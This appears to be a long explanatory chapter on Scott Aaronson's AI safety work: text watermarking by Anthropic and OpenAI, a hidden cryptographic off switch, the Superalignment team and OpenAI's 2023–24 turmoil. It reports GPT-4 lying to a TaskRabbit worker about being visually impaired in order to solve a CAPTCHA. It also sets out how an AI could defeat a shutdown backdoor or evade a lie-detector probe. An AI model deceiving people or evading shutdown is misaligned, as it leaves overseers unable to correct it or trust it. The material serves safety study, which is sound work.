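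In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from its Claude models with a scheme based on SynthID, and it credited Aaronson. He was gratified, although he said he had "shirked my duty by never publishing a paper about it". By the time he tried to write one, other researchers had absorbed the idea and moved on. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises the mark for models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. According to United Nations University, the mark applies worldwide and across Anthropic's products, but not yet to older models. Anthropic has said that anyone will be able to check a text, but on 6 November 2026 the Japanese website Timewell (2026) reported that the detector was still in private preview. Anthropic also warns, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), that the mark may appear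 in text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. A positive result therefore shows that Claude produced the wording, but the ideas may be someone else's.

### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, attacked Anthropic's watermark as an adulteration of the text. He found it "patently offensive" for anything except his own needs to influence text generated for him. In a second post, he acknowledged that a watermark might change only the source of the randomness, but he could not see how word choices could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning.

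Aaronson called Gruber an "ignoramus", at least on this topic. He replied that there is no original document for the watermark to spoil, because the model offers an enormous number of possible texts, most of them about equally good, and the server has to pick one at random anyway. Nobody without the key can tell a pseudorandom pick from a random one. Another reader was more charitable and pointed out that Gruber had relied on an explanation of a different kind of watermark, which makes a secret "green" list of tokens more probable at each step and so does change what the model tends to write.

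Bahri and Wieting's experiments partly support both readings. They had a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, answer 5,233 prompts, and used a larger one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to compare the answers with those the small model gave when it always chose the most likely token. Gemini preferred ordinary randomly sampled answers 49.6% of the time and answers with Aaronson's watermark 45.3% of the time. It preferred answers with the strongest version of the green list 26% of the time.

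Aaronson's original scheme had a different weakness. It always gives the same text for the same prompt, because the key and the preceding tokens determine every choice. When Gemini could take the best of three answers, its preference for the ordinary ones rose to 65.3%, but its preference for Aaronson's stayed at 45.3% because all three were identical. His reply to Gruber is right about a single answer, but a user who asks this version for several drafts would notice the difference. Aaronson credits *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) with a substantial improvement that makes marked and unmarked output indistinguishable, in the cryptographic sense, to anyone without the key. These figures don't measure Claude, which uses a scheme based on SynthID.

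### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) presented it as a response to the AI Act and called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that eligible users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would get the watermark in the EU over the following weeks. Customers who build on OpenAI's models could switch it on anywhere in the world. Only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector, because OpenAI was concerned about missed watermarks and false alarms. A month later, Timewell could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

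OpenAI set the detector to allow false alarms on 1% of unmarked passages, so a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would flag about 100 of them. In writing about psychology, the detector caught about 80% of marked passages that were 200 tokens long and about 95% of those that were 400 tokens long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less freedom in word choice. Changing a quarter of the words lowered the detection rate to 17%. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, 95% detection with 1% false alarms corresponds to a gap of about four standard deviations between marked and unmarked text. The gap was ten in the example with two equally likely tokens, but real text is often more predictable than that.

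OpenAI describes textGrain as an invisible statistical signal in the model's choice of words, and says it "matched or exceeded" the other methods OpenAI tested, including SynthID. That description fits Aaronson's scheme and many others, so it does not establish that textGrain is based on his work. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source and add details to its technical report, which may clarify whether it is.

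### An off switch and a game of Minesweeper

Aaronson's idea for a cryptographic off switch came from a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two other computer scientists. They argued that whoever trains certain simple machine-learning models can plant a backdoor, a secret input that triggers behaviour of the trainer's choice, and that nobody else can find it in any feasible amount of time, even with full access to the model. Some people took this as bad news for research that looks inside models, but Aaronson saw a possible safeguard. A superintelligent AI would have good reason to disable an ordinary off switch, so its makers could hide one in its weights. Even if the AI suspected the switch was there, it could remove it only by rebuilding itself from scratch, and might then lose abilities it wanted to keep. By 2025 he was less confident. Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and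 Neekon Vafa had found technical problems in the 2022 paper, and he thought it needed further work. More fundamentally, he saw that an AI might defeat a switch it cannot find, either by running inside a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown or by training a second AI that has the same goals but no switch. The off switch remains a research idea, and Aaronson now asks how to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up abilities it wants to keep.

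He also kept thinking about "Minesweeper Learning", which he had named on joining OpenAI and in which a wrong query can be fatal. In Minesweeper, each safe square shows how many of its neighbours hide mines. If a square shows 1 and has only one covered neighbour, the mine must be there, and knowing that may make other squares safe to open. A learner can expand its set of safe queries this way, but not always far enough. If one mine remains and is equally likely to be under either of two squares, the player must guess and loses half the time. Playing Minesweeper optimally is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. As far as Aaronson knew in 2022, nobody had worked out how hard typical boards are, or proved any useful bounds on an optimal player's chance of winning on a board of a given size with a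 given number of mines. The project clearly passed his test of being open to theory, but he had nothing to deploy, and he told the students he did not know whether it would feed directly into AI safety.

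## The second year, the 2024 resignations and Aaronson's judgement of OpenAI

Aaronson first agreed to work with OpenAI for one year, after which he planned to return to full-time teaching. In April 2023 Filan still introduced him as spending a year there. The first public sign of an extension came that summer in *Will AI Destroy Us?* (Aaronson, 2023), a podcast roundtable with Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Aaronson said he had accepted an offer to work with OpenAI "for two years now". He had recorded the conversation about a month before he posted it at the end of July, so he and OpenAI had probably agreed on the extension by the end of June. In November he told The Texas Orator that this was his second year, and wrote in his blog post *Updates!* that his contract would expire the following summer.

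He did not say in any of these places why he stayed on. Unfinished work may have been part of the reason, since he told the roundtable that the watermark had made major advances and might be ready to deploy soon.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI hoped that the Superalignment team, which Sutskever and Leike led from July 2023, would solve the core technical problems of controlling a superintelligent AI within four years. According to Fortune (2024), the company pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to it. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run many copies of it on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Critics asked how people who could not yet align an AI would know whether the AIs doing the research were helping them or working against them. This is again the problem of a weak verifier checking an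 untrusted prover, which complexity theorists study, so the team had good reason to want one.

The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI already had in 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. Later in May 2024 the same magazine reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

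Aaronson kept talking to Sutskever nearly every week. Sutskever believed that more computing power would keep making AI better at generalising from the known to the unknown, and that the next decade would bring far larger changes than the last year had. They discussed whether physics could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, for example with a physically unclonable function. This is a device whose tiny manufacturing irregularities make its responses impossible to duplicate.

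Aaronson also amused Sutskever with a quantum thought experiment. In the Elitzur–Vaidman bomb test, an experimenter uses interference to find out whether a bomb is live, and can make the chance of setting it off as small as desired. Aaronson pointed out that someone worried that an AGI would suffer could in principle use the same method to find out, almost certainly without ever creating it. But people mostly want to know what an AGI would do to the outside world, and measuring those effects would destroy the interference.

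### Warning bells and the board crisis

Coleman Hughes, who hosted the roundtable, asked what an AI safety researcher does all day. Apart from watermarking, Aaronson described two kinds of work that might give people early warning of a dangerous AI. One was a sort of lie detector from Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley. Even when a language model has learned to give false answers, such as that two plus two is five, the researchers can find an inner layer that represents what the training data treated as true. Yudkowsky predicted that a sufficiently clever AI would route its thoughts around the detector, and he asked what people would do next if a less clever one set it off.

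The other was testing for dangerous capabilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, Christiano's Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself, deceive people or make money. It could not copy itself or break into computer systems. But it worked out how to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it wrote that it was visually impaired. Aaronson wanted companies to run such tests before training and releasing a model, and to decide beforehand which results would make it too dangerous to release. Yudkowsky doubted anybody would stop, because people would say China would get ahead. Aaronson replied that the chances of stopping were much better if someone could point to a clear experiment.

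On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, a board member, took part in the decision. Within three days he said he regretted it and joined nearly all the staff in signing a letter that called on the board to bring Altman back and resign. Altman returned after five days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

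Aaronson knew no more about the affair than the press reported, which he found strange because he worked with one of the main participants. When the logician Robert Solovay asked whether he had signed the letter, Aaronson said he had not felt it was his place, as a contractor with an academic job to return to. He thought the board had "astronomically screwed up in messaging and execution", but he would not judge the decision itself without knowing what had prompted it.

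By the following May, he had drawn a lesson from the affair. He told a reader that there was never going to be a slowdown or a pause just because people who worry about AI safety were "getting bad vibes", and that it would take dramatic empirical evidence, from real life or a controlled experiment. He thought this made research on dangerous capabilities more important relative to other safety research.

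The crisis supports only part of this lesson. It showed that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive could not sustain its decision without reasons that convinced the staff. But the board never announced that it had found a danger. Its public complaint was about Altman's candour, and in a 2025 deposition Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. The affair therefore did not test whether a specific worry about safety could slow a company down. Aaronson had no firm answer when Yudkowsky asked him whether dramatic evidence would be enough.

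### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever and Leike both announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. Sutskever made no complaint and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build an AGI that was safe and beneficial. He said he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him. Leike explained three days later that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This on-the-record statement from someone who had led the team supports the report about the broken pledge. Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of the month.

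OpenAI split up the Superalignment team and moved its members to other groups. Aaronson responded in *Openness on OpenAI*, about a week after the announcements. He was sad to lose two people for whom he had developed "tremendous admiration". Sutskever's departure followed from the board crisis, but Leike's came as a shock.

Aaronson did not resign in protest. His leave was already due to end that summer, and he meant to spend the remaining months doing what he could for safety, such as helping to get the watermark deployed. OpenAI never deployed it. He also wrote that he had avoided the subject of AI risk for most of 15 years and that this now seemed "a huge mistake".

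A reader named Devdatt asked what watermarking had to do with preventing catastrophe, which was supposed to be the team's job. Aaronson admitted watermarking had never been a great fit and most of the people he worked with on deployment were on other teams. He defended it as a test of whether AI companies could coordinate on a safety measure that most people support but that might drive customers away from any one company that adopted it. He said Sutskever and Leike fully understood this argument. The companies did badly on that test, since OpenAI announced a text watermark only when European law required its competitors to have one too.

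### Were OpenAI's staff sincere?

Some critics had suspected from the start that OpenAI hired Aaronson for show. After two years there, he wrote that he had not come across any "smoke-filled room" in which insiders mocked people who believed the talk of safety. He said the people he had met were invariably smart, earnest and "dead serious about the mission", but admitted that he had dealt mostly with people who worked on or cared about safety.

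John Schilling, a regular commenter, answered that if such a room existed, nobody would have let Aaronson in without making him promise never to mention it. Seth Finkelstein compared him to a visitor to a Communist party congress who meets only sincere comrades and concludes that nobody is planning a purge. Aaronson replied that he had reported what he saw and had not claimed that the room could not exist. But he thought that by far the simplest explanation was that nearly everyone at OpenAI believed in building AGI for humanity's benefit, though to different extents and "with wildly different ways of operationalizing what it means".

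That qualification removes much of the reassurance. Michael Vassar, another commenter, argued that if very smart people all profess the same belief but mean wildly different things by it, they share a way of talking rather than a belief. A researcher may think "beneficial AGI" requires holding a model back until it is safe, while a manager thinks it requires releasing the model before a less careful rival releases theirs. Even if both are sincere, the company still has to decide whether to release the model.

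Aaronson's position also limited what he could see, because he was a contractor working mostly from Texas. In November 2023 he told a reader that "fortunately" he did not know or care that much about the models' capabilities and training methods, which he could say little about in public anyway. A commenter named Brian asked how anyone could understand a model's safety without knowing how it was trained. Not knowing this matters little for work on a theorem about interactive proofs, but it makes Aaronson a poor source on how OpenAI weighed safety against a release date.

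Pleasant dealings with the leaders don't settle the matter either. During the board crisis, a reader of the blog quoted Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI for two years before moving to DeepMind. Irving wrote that Altman was always nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions and had treated others worse, including close friends. This is also one man's account, but Irving had been a full-time employee.

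Schilling took the list of departures as a sign that anyone inside who was paying attention could see serious problems. Aaronson's best reply was that he knew most of the people who had left and had talked to many of them afterwards, and that their views of the leaders' motives were closer to his own than to Schilling's. Former staff had less reason than current staff to flatter the company, though some may have been afraid to criticise it.

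Days before Aaronson's post, the journalist Kelsey Piper had reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI soon released former employees from these promises. The first commenter on the post asked whether Aaronson had signed anything similar. He answered that, as far as he knew, he was under no non-disparagement agreement, nor any agreement whose existence he couldn't mention. As a temporary contractor, he had no equity to lose. He added that he never wanted to have to sign such an agreement.

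### Good intentions and bad incentives

Many of the critics' arguments did not depend on anyone at OpenAI lying. A commenter named MaxM thought the company's structure guaranteed the result whatever its leaders were like, because it offered people pay that might make them very rich and then expected them to risk all of it if ethical goals were not met. Aaronson found this kind of criticism the most persuasive. He thought critics should grant that the vast majority of employees had excellent intentions, and then argue that even this might not be enough.

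Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 without signing the non-disparagement agreement, gave an account that fits this argument. He told Fortune in August 2024 that people who focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". He also complained that the company's lobbyists influenced what researchers could publish. His worries began before the board crisis, but the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". He acknowledged that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

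A commenter named hnau had a more mundane explanation for Aaronson's experience. Technology companies often keep a team going to placate valued senior staff, and engineers call this a "science project". "And if you can't spot the science project at OpenAI… maybe it's you," hnau wrote. Aaronson did not answer. The explanation fits the facts that the team struggled for computing power, that the company did not release the watermark, and that it broke up the team within days of its leaders' departure. But the same facts also fit a company that valued the research and valued its products more, which is what Leike described when he complained that safety had taken a back seat. The difference between the two may not have mattered much for Aaronson's purposes.

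Aaronson argued that anyone who takes AI catastrophe seriously may reasonably hold OpenAI to "ridiculously, world-historically high standards" and criticise it for falling short. He said anyone who does not should judge it like other companies, and he thought it did really well by that standard. When a reader brought up the new ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's, Aaronson answered that companies had killed or debilitated millions of people by selling leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes despite knowing the dangers.

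Kokotajlo replied that the higher standard should apply to anyone who takes AGI seriously, whether or not they believe in stories about paperclips. Governments do not let SpaceX build nuclear missiles, he said, and a company that wants to build something comparably powerful should face stricter rules, if it is allowed to build it at all. Aaronson has said repeatedly that he takes catastrophe seriously, which also puts him on the stricter side. He never said whether OpenAI met the higher standard. He listed questions outsiders could fairly ask, including how much computing power should go to alignment and what governments should force companies to do, and wrote that he did not know the answers.

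In March 2023 Aaronson recounted that friends in the Bay Area had already asked him how he could defend the company's existence at all, when it had teamed up with Microsoft and baited Google into a race. He told them that his job was to make OpenAI's products safer and asked whether they would rather he stopped, which they did not want. This is a good defence of his taking the job, though not of the company.

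After he left, Aaronson talked about his time on the Superalignment team with Boeree and Kurganov, the hosts of the Win-Win podcast. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, had admired Aaronson's writing since his teens and devoted an episode to the interview. He said it confirmed his worst fears. He took it to mean that the AI companies had no idea how to make their systems safe and were pressing on recklessly instead of slowing down. Shapira took Aaronson's account at face value, so the staff's sincerity does not rebut his criticism. However, Aaronson could speak with authority only about the theoretical part of the work. His difficulties there are little evidence of what the company's experimenters had learned, though they support Shapira's point that nobody had anything like a proof of safety.

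### The group in Austin

After returning to Texas, Aaronson kept working on alignment alongside quantum computing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave him a three-year grant to build a theory and alignment group at the university. In late 2025 he was recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows for it. He also invited alignment researchers to send it their mathematical problems, because he wanted the group to be "a sort of theory consulting shop".

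One of its problems came from Christiano. Suppose a neural network takes 20 bits as input and produces 10 numbers, and that an output with all 10 numbers negative represents a catastrophe. If the network's weights are random and each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, a given input has a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of producing the catastrophe. There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, so about 1,024 of them should produce it. It would be an astonishing coincidence if none did, unless something in the network's structure prevented it.

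Christiano's No-Coincidence Conjecture is roughly that in such a case there is always a reason that somebody could write down briefly and a computer could check quickly. The check would show with, say, 99% confidence that the network is not a random one. A weak verifier needs this kind of short proof to show that a system will never do a particular terrible thing. Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that when a network has this property, it will usually be for some "totally inscrutable" reason.

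Christiano had stated the problem for random circuits because random neural networks were awkward to handle. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at Austin, worked out when the question makes sense for networks. That depends on the activation function, the nonlinear rule that each neuron applies to its input. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones, so its average output is positive. This pushes the responses to different inputs in the same direction. In a very wide random network, two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer of ReLU and 0.49 after two, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1 with more layers. A deep enough network then gives nearly the same output for every input, so there is no interesting coincidence to explain.

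Aaronson and Dunbar proved that, in random networks exponentially wider than they are deep, outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function averages zero over a standard bell curve. The S-shaped function tanh qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU minus its average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.4, also qualifies. The theorem does not settle whether Christiano is right, but it lets researchers study his question in something closer to a real AI model.

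Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center posed another problem. Researchers who look inside a finished model might learn more with the full record of its training, but that record is enormous. Neyman asked whether a computer could always efficiently produce a short digest that would serve just as well. Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let the training record be a very long number x, and let the model be the remainder when b^x is divided by N, where b is a fixed number and N is the product of two primes. Someone who knows x can also compute the remainder for c^x, for any other base c.

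A short digest does exist. If N is 33, or 3 × 11, the powers of any base that shares no factor with 33 repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps, so if x is 47, it is enough to remember 7, the remainder when 47 is divided by 20. But finding the 20 requires the factors of N, and nobody knows how to factor a very large N efficiently on an ordinary computer. Likewise, there might be a useful summary of a model's training that nobody can compute.

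In May 2024 a reader asked Aaronson whether safety would always lag behind capability if AI remained a purely experimental subject. "Well yes, that's the fear!" he answered, and he called for better theory. In an October 2025 talk to the UK AI Security Institute, he said recent progress in alignment had been real, and in places amazing, but "almost entirely empirical". Researchers had learned a great deal about training models on human feedback, breaking their safeguards, provoking them to scheme and looking inside them, but almost all of it came from trying things out and writing papers "with a lot of bar charts in them". He feared that methods with no theory behind them would fail against a superintelligence, when they mattered most. He said that after three years in the field he still had no systematic answer to what a theorist could do about that.
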